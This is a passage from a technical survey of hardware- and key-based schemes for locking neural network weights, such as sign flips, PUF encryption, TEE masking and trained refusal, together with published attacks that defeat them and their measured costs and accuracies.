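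The accuracy figures for wrong keys are at least as damaging. On ResNet-18 and the Vision Transformer, a random wrong key lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point, so a thief could use these networks without finding the key. This is probably because they have far more neurons than the key has bits. In the smallest network, a 128-bit key covers 128 of the 320 neurons in the middle layers, and a wrong key destroys the accuracy. The large drops that Chakraborty and colleagues measured therefore depend on how much of the network the key affects, not on sign flipping alone.

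Li and colleagues tested the attack on four networks that all use ReLU, including a Vision Transformer they modified for the purpose. Language models often use smooth functions without ReLU's sharp corner, so the one-bit test would have to change for them. The attacker also needs the network's scores, and Li and colleagues did not try the attack on a machine that returns only the top category. They argue that other arithmetic operations, or key bits attached to single weights, would be vulnerable to the same method, but they didn't test these variants. As a remedy, they suggest putting the key bits inside the accelerator's arithmetic units, so that each bit affects many results at once, but they leave that design to future work.

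This attack requires querying an authorised machine, so a thief who has only the file cannot mount it. Paying customers and deployers' employees have access to such a machine. Li and colleagues were studying model makers' property, but their method does not depend on who owns the model.

### Shuffling instead of flipping

The key can also determine where the weights go. Goldstein and colleagues designed a scheme for image networks that swaps pairs of filters within a layer. Filters are small blocks of weights that the network slides across the picture. Each key bit determines whether to undo one swap, and all the layers share the same key. The maker can prepare a differently shuffled copy for each user without retraining the network.

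On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, swapping filters under a 32-bit key reduced accuracy by 16.96% for ResNet-18, 21.68% for AlexNet and 61.64% for ResNet-50. Swapping only rows or columns inside the filters reduced it by 2% or less with keys of up to 64 bits. Goldstein and colleagues see a use for such small losses in what they call stealth mode, where the locked network still predicts each category about as often as before, so a thief may not realise that it is locked. HPNN lacks this property, because in their test a wrong key made the network predict some categories far more often than others.

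A stealthy network, which gives plausible wrong answers under the wrong key, is useful against thieves but can also endanger its rightful user. If an authorised machine loads the wrong key after a repair, the network gives wrong answers with no error message. A decryption gate with an authentication tag would instead prevent the network from starting. This danger is an inference from research on protecting makers' property, but it would matter especially to a deployer such as a hospital, which would have to run test cases with known answers to notice the fault.

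Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *RBNN*, use shuffling to store several networks in a single set of weights, trained so that one order recognises photographs, another reads digits and a third recognises sounds. They fitted up to seven tasks, each within about 1% of the accuracy of a network trained for that task alone. A key is the starting value for a random number generator, which produces a different order for each layer. The key thus selects a task, and an invalid key gives an order that works for none. Qiu and colleagues also combine a user's key with one from the device's PUF, so a maker could sell one task to one person on one device.

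### Drawing the key from the chip

A PUF is attractive for an arithmetic gate because the key is not stored in the chip's permanent memory, where an attacker could read it out. *Efficient and Encrypted Inference using Binarized Neural Networks within In-Memory Computing* (Rajendran, Deb and Chattopadhyay, 2025) presents such a gate for chips that multiply inside the memory that stores the weights. These chips are designed to avoid moving the weights around, and decrypting the weights before each use would defeat that purpose.

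Their network is binarised, meaning that every weight and every value passed between layers is either +1 or −1. A neuron adds up its products to get a total y, compares y with a threshold B, and outputs +1 if y − B is zero or more and −1 otherwise. When the PUF bit R is 1, the chip stores the neuron's weights with their signs flipped, and flips the neuron's output back at the end. The threshold also has to change, to

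B* = (1 − 2R)B + 2R

so that a threshold of B becomes −B + 2 when R is 1. The extra 2 deals with ties. Suppose y and B are both 0, so that the original neuron outputs +1. With flipped weights the total is still 0. If the threshold also stayed at 0, the neuron would output +1, and the final flip would turn this into −1, which is wrong. With the threshold at 2, the difference is −2, the neuron outputs −1, and the flip gives the correct +1. Rajendran and colleagues prove that the outputs match for every input, using the fact that y and B are always even.

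They combined sign flips with swaps and tested the combination on a network that recognizes handwritten digits. The network was right 96.74% of the time with the key and between 7.66% and 13.3% of the time without it, which is about as good as guessing. In their earlier work, the extra circuits used less than 1% of the chip's power.

This hides much less than encryption normally does, although Rajendran and colleagues call it a very special case of fully homomorphic encryption. In one version, 768 key bits protect a first layer of about 400,000 weights (784 × 512). Flipping a neuron reverses the signs of all its weights together, so an attacker can read them all except for one overall sign. Rajendran and colleagues assume the attacker can read the stored weights but never reach the PUF. They measured how the network performs without the key, but did not test whether an attacker could deduce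 the key from the device's answers, as Li and colleagues did with HPNN.

*A PUF-Based Approach for Copy Protection of Intellectual Property in Neural Network Models* (Dorfmeister, Ferrarotti and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different kind of theft, in which a manufacturer clones an industrial machine and copies its software. *Hardware-Dependent Encryption for AI Models* (2024), from their research centre, SCCH, gives a second aim, which is to stop outsiders from running a model to infer its training data. This would matter to a deployer that had trained a model further on its own records.

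Dorfmeister and colleagues encrypt some of the weights in one layer. For each chosen weight, they pick a random input to the PUF, called a challenge, and XOR the weight's bits with the PUF's response. A helper file records which weights they changed and the challenge for each. When the program loads the model, it sends the PUF the same challenges and XORs again, which restores the original weights. On a cloned machine, the PUF gives different responses, so the second XOR scrambles the weights again instead of restoring them.

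Dorfmeister and colleagues tested weight encryption on four small networks, which recognise digits, clothing, spoken commands and the sentiment of film reviews. Encrypting 5% of one layer's weights caused a clear drop in accuracy, and with 10–20% encrypted, the film-review network did no better than guessing. The helper file needs 12 bytes for each encrypted weight. For 20% of the 100,352 weights in the digit network's layer, that comes to about 240 kB, but the researchers report 2.3 MiB, roughly ten times as much, and don't explain the difference.

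The PUF was simulated, so the result is less certain for real chips. A real PUF gets some bits wrong, and the published procedure has no error correction. If each response bit had a 1% chance of error, about 27% of the encrypted 32-bit weights would be decrypted with at least one wrong bit. Many of these errors would be harmless because they would change only a weight's last digits, but some would be large.

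This is a decryption gate, since the PUF restores the weights at load time and inference then runs as usual. Dorfmeister and colleagues acknowledge that they defend only against an attacker who studies the stored files, and that the decrypted model stays in main memory. An attacker who can query the PUF on the target machine can decrypt the weights with the helper file. They suggest decrypting each weight just before use and encrypting it again afterwards, but they have not built this, and it would slow down every inference.

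### Fingerprints of ordinary hardware

Most machines have no dedicated PUF circuit and no sign-flipping accelerator. Clifford and colleagues asked whether ordinary graphics cards differ enough to serve as keys. In their hard locks, the program measures some property of the card, turns the result into a key, and uses it to unscramble the weights as it loads them.

They tried three properties. The first, the clock count, yields at most 20 bits. The second is rounding error. Different cards round the results of long calculations slightly differently, and the program computes a hash of the error. Cards of the same model agree, but the result changes with the version of the machine-learning software, so an update could lock out a rightful user. The third is the state of a card's memory cells at power-on, which can act as a PUF. It yields more than 256 bits, with an estimated error rate of 5%.

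Clifford and colleagues encrypted the weights of a small test network in the standard way and measured 0.3 seconds of processor time per guess at the key. At that speed, one processor would take 3.6 days to try every 20-bit key and about 10⁶⁹ years to try every 256-bit key.

Correctly decrypted weights usually follow a bell curve, whereas a wrong key gives evenly spread values, so an attacker can reject a wrong guess without running the network. Clifford and colleagues transform the weights before encryption so that wrong keys also produce a bell curve. The attacker then has to run the network on test data after each guess, which takes 1.3 seconds. In a version that also shuffles the weights, each guess takes 2.7 seconds, so trying all 20-bit keys would take 33 days on one processor or eight hours on a hundred. Each guess would take longer for larger networks because they take longer to run.

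In practice the attacker needs far fewer guesses, because the clock count is not a secret. Clifford and colleagues list the values for eight Nvidia cards. Two of the cards vary within a narrow range and each of the others has a fixed value, which makes 804 possible values in total. If the authorised card is one of these eight, trying every value would take 4 to 36 minutes. An attacker who owns the same type of card doesn't have to guess.

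Their soft locks need no key. They use the fact that some chips have special circuits for networks with many zero weights, or for particular number formats. Clifford and colleagues retrain the network to minimise

L(p₁) + λ(ε − L(p₂))²

where L(p) is the network's error after setting a fraction p of its weights to zero. The first term rewards accuracy at the permitted fraction p₁. The second pushes the error at the forbidden fraction p₂ towards a high target ε, and λ sets the balance between the two. After this training, ResNet-18 was 93% accurate on CIFAR-10 in its permitted form and 10% accurate with a quarter of its weights set to zero. The method does not work for every pair of formats. When Clifford and colleagues tried to separate two 8-bit number formats, accuracy in the permitted format fell to 47%, and the forbidden one was only 6 points worse.

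A thief can get around a soft lock by imitating the missing circuits in software. In one test on a language model with 2.7 billion weights, this roughly halved the speed, from 4,692 to 2,468 tokens a second. The thief can also retrain the network. When the forbidden form had half its weights set to zero, about five passes through the training data restored its accuracy, although networks locked with a smaller fraction of zeroed weights did not fully recover. In some cases, adding random noise to the weights was enough, which takes almost no computation.

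Because none of these locks is secure on its own, Clifford and colleagues present them as a supplement to encryption and protected hardware. They add that the locks don't prevent functional extraction.

### Wrong keys chosen on purpose

The wrong keys discussed so far were random, and were judged only by how much accuracy they destroy. An attacker who can install a key may prefer one that barely changes overall accuracy but causes many errors on a narrow set of inputs.

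A network's arithmetic can also depend on a key through locks on the accelerator's circuits, which chip designers use to stop a factory from selling unauthorised copies. These locks work at a lower level than HPNN's sign flips. In the attack that Karimian describes, each query to a working chip rules out the keys that give a different answer, so if wrong keys fail on many inputs, a few queries eliminate nearly all of them. Designers responded with locks in which each wrong key fails on very few inputs. In two well-known schemes, a wrong key of k bits fails on 1 in 2ᵏ inputs, or about one in a million for a 20-bit key. Liu (2020) proves in *Emerging Opportunities and Challenges in Hardware Security* that the more errors a wrong key causes, the easier it is to find the right one. Neural networks make this trade-off worse because they tolerate small errors, so a network may run almost normally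 on a chip with the wrong key. Liu proposes a lock in which wrong keys mainly cause errors large enough to disrupt a network.

Xu, Liu and colleagues showed in *Exploiting Logic Locking for a Neural Trojan Attack on Machine Learning Accelerators* (2023) that an attacker can also use these rare errors for sabotage. A wrong key always produces the same errors on the same inputs, so an attacker can search for a key whose errors fall mainly on one category. In their scenario, a dishonest factory makes extra chips, sets such a key and sells them. On the largest accelerator they tested, the chosen key cut accuracy by 74% for the target category and by an average of 1.7% for the others, without any change to the network's weights.

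A digest of the weight file would not reveal this sabotage, and an overall accuracy test might miss it. If the losses are percentage points, average accuracy across 100 equally common categories would fall by only about 2.4 points. *The Impact of Logic Locking on Confidentiality* found that a single malicious key could also leak secrets, exposing over 70% of the encryption key in a locked cryptographic circuit. Xu and colleagues were studying chip designers' property, but a deployer that bought locked accelerators would face a similar risk. It would have to trust whoever set the key, or test every category separately against a chip known to be good.

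## Can a trusted chip take part in every forward pass?

HPNN's sign flips act in every forward pass, but they need an accelerator with special circuits. Partial TEE execution also gates every pass, and it works with an ordinary GPU. The GPU stores scrambled weights and does nearly all the arithmetic, while a TEE on the main processor holds the secret that makes the results usable. A thief who copies the GPU's memory gets weights that give wrong answers.

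Designers developed this split for machines whose GPU has no TEE of its own. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPU TEEs are still largely confined to recent Nvidia server hardware. On that hardware, a whole model can run in protected mode with little loss of speed. Phones and desktops usually have a TEE only in the main processor, and *TransLinkGuard* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2024) puts the slowdown from running a whole language model inside one at about 50 times. Some early designs kept a few layers in the TEE and left the rest unprotected on the GPU, but an attacker could copy those layers and retrain the missing ones.

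### Masking, offloading and restoring

The numbers that one layer passes to the next are called activations. Suppose the activation is (2, 1) and the next weight matrix W has the rows (1, 2) and (0, 3). The correct result is 2·(1, 2) + 1·(0, 3) = (2, 7). The TEE can have the GPU do this multiplication without revealing the activation:

1. The TEE adds a secret random vector, the mask. With the mask (3, 5), it sends the GPU (5, 6).
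2. The GPU multiplies (5, 6) by W and returns (5, 28).
3. The TEE subtracts the mask's effect, which is the mask multiplied by W: 3·(1, 2) + 5·(0, 3) = (3, 21). This leaves (2, 7).

For any activation a and mask m,

(a + m)W − mW = aW

Real systems round the numbers to integers and calculate modulo a large prime, so that a masked value is equally likely to be anything in the range. Tramèr and Boneh (2018) introduced this division of work between a TEE and an untrusted GPU in *Slalom*. They wanted to keep users' inputs private and detect false results from the GPU, but they left the weights readable. Later designers adapted the method to protect the weights.

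### TransLinkGuard's permutations

TransLinkGuard hides the weights by shuffling the rows of each matrix. In the example, the GPU stores the rows in the order (0, 3), (1, 2). A thief who feeds the activation (2, 1) into this matrix gets (1, 8) instead of (2, 7). On the authorised machine, the TEE shuffles the masked activation in the same way and sends (6, 5) to the GPU, which returns 6·(0, 3) + 5·(1, 2) = (5, 28), as before. The TEE then subtracts (3, 21) to get (2, 7).

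The mask hides the shuffle. The GPU computed the activation (2, 1), so an attacker who controls the machine can read it. Without a mask, the attacker would see (2, 1) enter the TEE and (1, 2) come out, which reveals the swap. With the mask, (6, 5) comes out. That could be a swapped activation with the mask (3, 5) or an unswapped one with the mask (4, 4), and the attacker can't tell which.

Each layer has its own secret order. In a model whose activations have 4,096 numbers, the number of possible orders has about 13,000 digits. The TEE masks and shuffles the activation before each layer's last matrix multiplication, then removes the mask and puts the result in the next layer's order. The model therefore needs the TEE in every layer for every token.

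Li, Xie and colleagues tested the design against an attacker who copies the scrambled weights and retrains them on less than 1% of the original training data. Across five language models, this attacker did on average 1.01 times as well as one who had no weights. On a set of school mathematics problems, LLaMA2-7B answered 42.68% correctly, and the attacker's retrained copy answered 0.47% correctly. An attacker who knew the design and trained a replacement for the TEE's step reached 5.29%.

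The TEE performed less than 0.1% of the arithmetic during inference. This figure is a poor measure of speed because it leaves out the time spent moving data in and out of the TEE. It also leaves out the calculation of the mask's effect, mW, which Li, Xie and colleagues assign to the model provider or to the TEE in an "offline phase".

### ShadowNet and Soter

*ShadowNet* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2020) describes a similar system for image networks on phones. The system multiplies each filter by a secret number and adds a random filter to it. It then shuffles the results together with the random filters, so a layer with 64 filters might end up with 76. The GPU applies all of them to the masked activation. Its output includes the random filters' results, so the TEE can subtract those without calculating them, then divide by the secret numbers.

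On a phone development board, ShadowNet increased inference time by between 61% and 221%. A demonstration program running MobileNets, a small image classifier, slowed from six images a second to 2.5. Most of the added time came from the masks. They took up 37 MB, more than twice the 17 MB of the network's main weights, and loading them into the TEE took about 200 milliseconds per image. Using the GPU sped up three of the four protected networks by only 9–13% and slowed the fourth by 12%. Sun and colleagues attribute this partly to the repeated handovers between processor and GPU.

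*SOTER* (Shen, Qi and colleagues, 2022) describes a system for edge devices that disguises the weights more simply, by multiplying all the weights in a layer by one secret number. If that number is 4, the GPU stores the rows (4, 8) and (0, 12), returns (8, 28) for the activation (2, 1), and the TEE divides by 4 to get (2, 7). This was up to 72.6% faster than running the whole model in the TEE. However, the ratios between the weights in a layer stay the same, so the attacker lacks only one number per layer.

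Soter also tests whether the GPU is computing correctly. The TEE stores ten inputs with their correct outputs, derives new test inputs from them, and mixes these with the real activations. If it has stored that (3, 5) gives (3, 21), it can send (6, 10), which should give (6, 42). A wrong answer shows that someone has tampered with the computation. Shen and colleagues designed this test to protect the model maker's service, but it also matters to a deployer worried about altered answers.

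### The cost of a fresh mask

In the third step of the masking example, calculating the mask's effect takes four multiplications, as many as the original problem. If the TEE chooses a new mask each time and calculates its effect, it saves no work by using the GPU and could just multiply the activation by W itself.

Saini, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise*, measured the overhead for LLaMA-3 8B, using TransLinkGuard's method on an Intel processor with a TEE. The 14,336 × 4,096 matrix takes up 224 MB in the integer format that masking requires, but many TEEs on consumer devices have 128 MB of memory or less. Even with enough memory, the multiplication took more than 70 milliseconds per layer, or over two seconds per token for the model's 32 layers.

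The effects can be calculated in advance, but each can be used only once. ShadowNet's design calls for a new mask in every layer for every image. At 37 MB per image and 2.5 images a second, an hour of use would consume about 330 GB of prepared masks. A phone can't store that much, so it would have to keep preparing new masks, which requires the heavy arithmetic it was supposed to hand to the GPU.

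The cheap solution is to prepare a few masks and combine them. The TEE stores K masks n₁, …, n_K with their effects n₁W, …, n_KW. For each use it picks random numbers α₁, …, α_K and calculates

m = α₁n₁ + … + α_K n_K

mW = α₁(n₁W) + … + α_K(n_KW)

The second line needs no multiplication by W. With ten stored masks, the memory for one layer of LLaMA-3 8B falls from 224 MB to 0.7 MB, and the time falls from 70 ms to 0.23 ms.

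### Why combined masks give the secret away

Suppose the TEE stores only one mask, (3, 5), and multiplies it by a new random number each time. The resulting masks, such as (3, 5), (6, 10) and (−3, −5), all lie on one line through the origin, so they leave part of the activation exposed. For any activation (x, y), the value of 5x − 3y is the same before and after masking, because the mask cancels: 5·3 − 3·5 = 0. For example, the activation (2, 1) becomes (5, 6) with the original mask and (8, 11) with the doubled mask, and all three give 7.

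With ten stored masks, every combination lies in a space of at most ten dimensions, however randomly the TEE chooses the α's. An activation in LLaMA-3 8B has 14,336 numbers at this point in the layer, so at least 14,326 dimensions have no mask. An attacker who observes enough masked values can work out which ten dimensions the masks fill and ignore them. That leaves the shuffled activation, which reveals the secret order when compared with the original. Saini and colleagues found that the attack failed with fewer observations than stored masks and always succeeded once the attacker had identified the whole space.

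They ran the attack on simulated versions of the protocol at the dimensions of four large models, using a single processor thread.

| Model | Memory for one layer's last matrix | Time to recover that matrix's secret order |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3 8B | 224 MB | 6.2 minutes |
| Gemma 3 27B | 441 MB | 14.3 minutes |
| LLaMA-3 70B | 896 MB | 25.4 minutes |
| LLaMA-3.1 405B | 3.25 GB | 100.7 minutes |

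At this rate, the 32 matrices of LLaMA-3 8B would take a little over three hours. The same weakness exposes the order used between layers, so the attacker can unscramble the whole model. The reconstructed LLaMA-3 8B matched the original's 82.34% accuracy on mathematics problems. It produced 240 tokens a second, 13 times as many as the protected version's 18.

The attack also defeats Soter's tests. All the test inputs lie in a ten-dimensional space, and real activations generally lie outside it, so an attacker can tell the two apart, answer the tests correctly and return false results for the rest.

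These results apply to systems that reuse a fixed set of masks. Soter does so by design. TransLinkGuard's paper says only that the masks' effects are calculated offline, and Saini and colleagues added the fixed set to their simulation because they saw no other practical way to run the method on a large model. The attack also requires control of an authorised machine, since the attacker has to send inputs to the TEE and read its outputs. A thief who has only the copied weights couldn't use it. In this research the attacker is usually a customer who wants to steal the maker's model. For a deployer that owns the machines, the equivalent attacker would be an administrator or an intruder.

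### Defences against mask reuse

Using a different random selection of the stored masks each time doesn't help, because all the selections lie in the same space and the attacker only needs more observations. Storing more masks doesn't help much either, because the attack time grows only in proportion to their number. A TEE with 128 MB has room for at most 56 masks per layer of LLaMA-3 8B. Covering all 14,336 dimensions would take about 34 GB, and combining that many masks would need 4.5 times as many multiplications as computing the effect of a fresh one.

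Fresh masks remove the flaw but make the system 37 to 55 times slower. In tests by Saini and colleagues, the first token for a 128-token prompt took 187 seconds with fresh masks, compared with 3.61 seconds with stored masks. For eight requests processed together, fresh masks cut output from 18.6 tokens a second to 0.5.

They also suggest that a trusted server could calculate the effects and send them to the device in batches, each for one use. The TEE and the server could generate the masks from a shared starting value, so the server would only have to send the effects. For LLaMA-3 8B, they would take up about 0.5 MB per token, or half a gigabyte for a 1,000-token answer. The server would also have to do nearly a quarter of the model's multiplications, which undermines the case for running the model on the device. As with short leases, the model would stop whenever the server did, so a deployer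 would depend on the maker unless it ran the server itself.

A TEE could also refuse suspicious requests, such as long series of artificial inputs. Saini and colleagues did not test this defence, and they note that it would make the attack harder but would not fix the flaw.

### When the original model is public

Even perfect masks protect only the activations. The scrambled weights sit in the GPU's memory, and an attacker can study them there without involving the TEE. This is especially dangerous when the protected model is a fine-tuned version of a public one, because fine-tuning usually changes weights only slightly.

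Suppose the public model has a row (2, 3), and fine-tuning changes it to (2.1, 2.9). Shuffling moves the row, and multiplying it by a Soter-style secret factor of 4 gives (8.4, 11.6). The new row still points within about two degrees of (2, 3). In a real model each row has hundreds or thousands of numbers, and unrelated rows rarely point in such similar directions. The attacker can therefore match the scrambled rows with the public ones and put them back in order.

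*Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested an attack of this type on four models with up to 1.5 billion weights. The attacker had the public model and at most 1% of the training data for the task. Against TransLinkGuard's shuffling, the stolen models averaged 90.59% accuracy, compared with 91.11% for an attacker with the plain weights and 62.51% for one who could only fine-tune the public model. Four other published scrambling methods protected the models no better.

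Designers have tried to hide the directions too. ArrowCloak adds a different multiple of one secret vector to each column of a weight matrix before shuffling the columns. This repeats the mistake of the fixed masks, since all the additions lie on one line. Liu and colleagues removed the additions and recovered at least 99.92% of the shuffled positions, without querying the device or using any task data. They then attacked stronger versions of ArrowCloak that use several secret vectors, on a language model whose columns have 768 numbers. With 64 vectors, the stolen model agreed with the original on 95.53% of test inputs. With 512, it agreed on 48.05%, but the TEE has to do much more work. Zhou and colleagues note that adding independent random numbers to every weight would be secure, but removing their effect would take as much computation as the original multiplication.

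They propose mixing the rows and columns with one another, which made their own attack no more effective than that of an attacker without the weights. They did not adapt the attack to the new defence and don't claim the defence is secure in general.

This weakness could matter more to deployers than the reuse of masks. Zhou and colleagues were studying makers' property, but an open model that an organisation fine-tunes on its own records is also the kind of model these attacks recover. An insider who copies the GPU's memory needs no further access to the authorised machine.

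### What a slower chip could still do

Moving data is slow even with a fast TEE. In Zhou and colleagues' prototype, one block of a small language model took 903 milliseconds with their defence. The GPU's calculations took about five of those milliseconds, and transfers and the TEE's own work took the rest. They wrote the prototype in Python and used a slow connection between the GPU and the TEE, so a commercial system should be faster. *AegisGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports the same bottleneck in a different design, which keeps all of a model's adapters (small sets of added weights trained on private data) in a TEE.

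A secure element could not keep up with TransLinkGuard's method, which passes about 37,000 numbers into and out of the trusted part for each token at each layer of LLaMA-3 8B. At four bytes each, that comes to 4.7 MB per token across all layers. The NXP secure element's link would take 11 seconds to transfer that much, or about three hours for a 1,000-token answer. A single mask and its effect for one layer also take up 74 kB, more than the chip's protected memory can hold.

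The chip might be fast enough if it did less. *CoreGuard* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2024) presents a successor to TransLinkGuard that reduces the TEE's work. According to the review *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026), each layer's output is already shuffled for the next layer. If a design of this kind needed the trusted part only once per token, to reorder 4,096 two-byte numbers, the NXP link could carry about 25 tokens a second. But the chip has little room for masks, and without them anyone can learn the reordering by sending the chip 4,096 different numbers and seeing where each one ends up.

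The chip could instead hold a small final layer. A classifier that sorts the 768 outputs of a small language model into two categories has about 1,500 weights, which fit in 3 kB. Sending it the 768 numbers would take under four milliseconds. However, such a layer only multiplies and adds, so an attacker could calculate all its weights from 769 suitable inputs and their exact scores, which would take about three seconds of traffic to collect.

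Both ideas fail because simple arithmetic on a few thousand numbers is easy to reconstruct from its inputs and outputs. Encryption and digital signatures don't have this weakness, but their results aren't directly useful in a matrix multiplication, and weights are exposed in memory once ordinary software decrypts them.

A secure element therefore needs a faster trusted component, such as a TEE or an accelerator with a built-in decryption engine. The chip could give that component a new signed permission for each forward pass, much as VECODI's microcontroller requires a token for every run. If each signature takes 0.3 seconds, the model can generate only about three tokens a second, too slow for most uses of a language model. One permission for every 100 tokens would be more practical. At 50 tokens a second, generating 100 tokens would take 2.3 seconds instead of two, or still two if the component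 requested the permission early. The chip would then limit how much the model can run, while the secrecy of the weights would depend on the faster component.

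## Can someone who holds the weights train or edit the gate away?

An attacker can remove the lock without access to the authorised hardware by copying the weights and changing them until the network works without the key. The usual method is fine-tuning, which is further training on a small set of examples. Fine-tuning restored much of the accuracy of Chakraborty and colleagues' locked networks. How well other gates resist removal depends mostly on how much of what the network has learned is still in the copied file.

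### A key added to the activations

Yan (2026), in *SpanKey*, tests a gate that runs on ordinary processors. The deployer keeps a secret matrix B with m rows and d columns, where d is the number of activations at some layer and m is much smaller. For each use, the deployer picks m random numbers α and combines the rows of B into a key:

k = αᵀB

The software then injects the key into the layer's activations h, either by adding it or by multiplying:

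h′ = h + γk

h′ = h ⊙ (1 + γ tanh(k))

γ sets the strength, ⊙ multiplies matching entries, and tanh maps each entry of the key to a value between −1 and 1. Suppose B has the rows (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), and α is (2, −1). The key is then (2, −1, 1). With γ = 0.5 and activations (4, 3, 2), adding gives (5, 2.5, 2.5) and multiplying gives about (5.9, 1.9, 2.8).

Every valid key in this example has a third number equal to the sum of the first two. In general, the valid keys fill an m-dimensional subspace, and Yan proves that on average (d − m)/d of a random key's squared length lies outside it. With 512 activations and 8 rows, that is 98.4%. A wrong key therefore pushes the activations in directions that did not occur in training, which may or may not change the network's answers.

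### Key absorption

Yan first trained networks with correct keys only. A ResNet-18 with multiplicative keys classified 90.4% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly with a correct key, 90.1% with a wrong key and 81.8% with no key. Yan calls this key absorption. The training doesn't penalise right answers under a wrong key, and because α changes at every training step, the key acts as random noise that the network can learn to ignore to reduce its errors.

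A simple approximation shows how quickly the gate weakens. Let M be the margin by which the right category's score beats a rival's, and let the vector u describe how strongly that margin responds to each activation. A random wrong key raises the margin as often as it lowers it, and the rival wins with probability

Φ(−M / (γ‖u‖))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and ‖u‖ is the length of u. If M equals γ‖u‖, the rival wins 16% of the time. If training halves the network's sensitivity, this falls to 2.3%, and at a third of the sensitivity it is about 0.1%.

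Adding the key gave no better protection. A wrong key cut accuracy to 31.7%, but the network scored 84.4% with either a correct key or no key, so a thief running the weights on another machine could skip the step that adds the key.

### Training the network to refuse

Yan's remedy is to include unauthorised runs in the training, with a "deny loss" that penalises useful answers:

L = L_correct + λ L_deny

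The first term is the usual error with correct keys, and λ, set to 0.1, weights the second. Yan tried three main versions of L_deny for runs with a wrong key:

- The entropy version rewards the network for spreading its probabilities evenly over all the categories.
- The margin version penalises the network unless the right category's score is at least 1.0 lower with a wrong key than with a correct one.
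- The reject version adds an eleventh category, "reject", and trains the network to choose it.

| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | No key | Correct key | Wrong key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added key, no deny loss | 84.4% | 84.4% | 31.7% |
| Multiplied key, no deny loss | 81.8% | 90.4% | 90.1% |
| Multiplied key, entropy | 47.8% | 79.2% | 64.4% |
| Multiplied key, margin | 77.1% | 90.1% | 88.8% |
| Multiplied key, reject class | 0% | 90.3% | 0% |

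The entropy version also makes the network worse for authorised users, because the same layers have to support confident answers with a correct key and vague answers with a wrong one. Under the margin version, a network can meet the target and still answer correctly with a wrong key. For example, if the right category scores 9 with a correct key and 8 with a wrong one, the network has met the target, but 8 may still be the highest score.

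The reject class separates the two cases completely, at least by this measure. But a network that could no longer tell the ten categories apart would still be right about 10% of the time by luck, so an accuracy of 0% means that "reject" scored highest every time. The other ten scores may still be in a sensible order, and an attacker could ignore the reject score and take the highest of the rest. Yan's security tests don't include this attack.

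The method also works on small language models. Yan fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B, an open model with half a billion weights, to judge the sentiment of film reviews. After two passes through the training data, the model was right 94.5% of the time with a correct key and rejected every input when the key was wrong. Yan also tested the entropy version on text generation with GPT-2, measuring perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens the model is choosing between. Perplexity was 14.8 with a correct key and about 38,000 to 42,000 without one. GPT-2's vocabulary is about 50,000 tokens, so the locked model was close to guessing. A deployer could therefore add such a gate to an open model it had downloaded.

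SpanKey uses no protected hardware, so the deployer would have to add some to protect B. In Yan's test, an attacker who knew B reached 99.2% accuracy on handwritten digits with one random valid key, and 300 further attempts improved this by only 0.1 points. Protecting B would not be enough, because any valid key works for any input, and an intruder who captures one can keep using it. Injecting the key inside a TEE doesn't hide it if the rest of the network runs outside, because the intruder can subtract the activations that enter the TEE from those that leave it to get γk.

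### Fifty labelled digits

Yan then gave the attacker the weights but not B, γ or the places where the software injects the key. These tests used a small network for handwritten digits, trained with the reject class.

Without a key, the network rejected 99.2% of the digits in one test, while in another it rejected 81.7% and classified 18.3% correctly. Yan doesn't explain the difference.

Fine-tuning succeeded almost at once. The attacker deleted the reject category from the final layer and trained the network for ten passes over a few labelled digits. In another test, the attacker kept only the part of the network up to the first injection point and trained a new classifier on its output. The table compares both attacks with training a new network on the same digits. Where Yan tried two variants, it lists the better result.

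| Labelled digits | Fine-tuned gated network | New classifier on the first layer | New network from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 97.9% | 58.8% | 64.8% |
| 100 | 98.7% | 72.1% | 72.3% |
| 500 | 98.9% | 88.5% | 88.9% |
| 1,000 | 99.0% | 92.1% | 93.4% |
| 5,000 | 99.1% | 96.2% | 96.9% |

Retraining the stolen weights on 50 example digits worked better than training without them on 5,000. Retraining only the final layer worked as well as retraining the whole network, so the earlier layers must have kept nearly everything they had learned. The gate was mostly a bias in the last layer towards choosing "reject".

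Yan argues that the other attack failed because the keys contaminate the early layers' output. The comparison doesn't establish this, because the attacker's classifier had fewer trainable layers than the new network. A fair test would cut an ungated network at the same point. In any case, an attacker who can fine-tune the whole network doesn't need this method.

Recognizing digits is an easy task, and nobody has reported the same attack on Yan's larger networks. Yan still rates fine-tuning as the most realistic threat and recommends limiting queries and changing the key regularly. Neither measure helps once someone has stolen the weights, because the thief can query a private copy without limit and later key changes don't affect that copy.

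### Withholding the largest weights

*Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) instead removes part of the network from the file. Its system, ADALOC, ranks the neurons or filters in each layer by the total size of their weights and replaces the top 5% with zeros. The removed values are the key, which a TEE can store. Without the key, accuracy fell to about the level of guessing. An image classifier fell from 81.4% to 1.2% on CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, and a language model that sorts news into four subjects fell from 87.2% to 25.3%.

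ADALOC is designed for networks that keep changing after release. In one experiment, a network trained on handwritten digits was locked and then fine-tuned for CIFAR-10. With three earlier locks, the updated network scored between 80.1% and 93.4% without its key, so the owner's fine-tuning had removed the lock. With ADALOC, the owner fine-tunes only the withheld weights and freezes the other 95%. The updated network scored 10.0% without the key and 91.3% with it, compared with 94.3% for ordinary fine-tuning.

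That would suit a deployer that regularly fine-tunes a model on its own records, because the copies already on disk stay useless and only the key has to change. The loss of accuracy was larger on some language tasks, with one model that judges the sentiment of tweets falling from 74.5% to 66.2%. The key is also large. Five per cent of the weights in a language model with 7 billion weights take up 700 MB at two bytes each, while Wang, Ma and colleagues put the secure memory typically available to a trusted application at around 10 MB.

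The attacker in the lock-removal test had the locked weights and up to 20% of the training data, which is 10,000 photographs for CIFAR-10. Fine-tuning reached at most 26.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10, 28.3% on Fashion-MNIST and 6.1% on CIFAR-100. Authorised users got between 88.9% and 92.6%.

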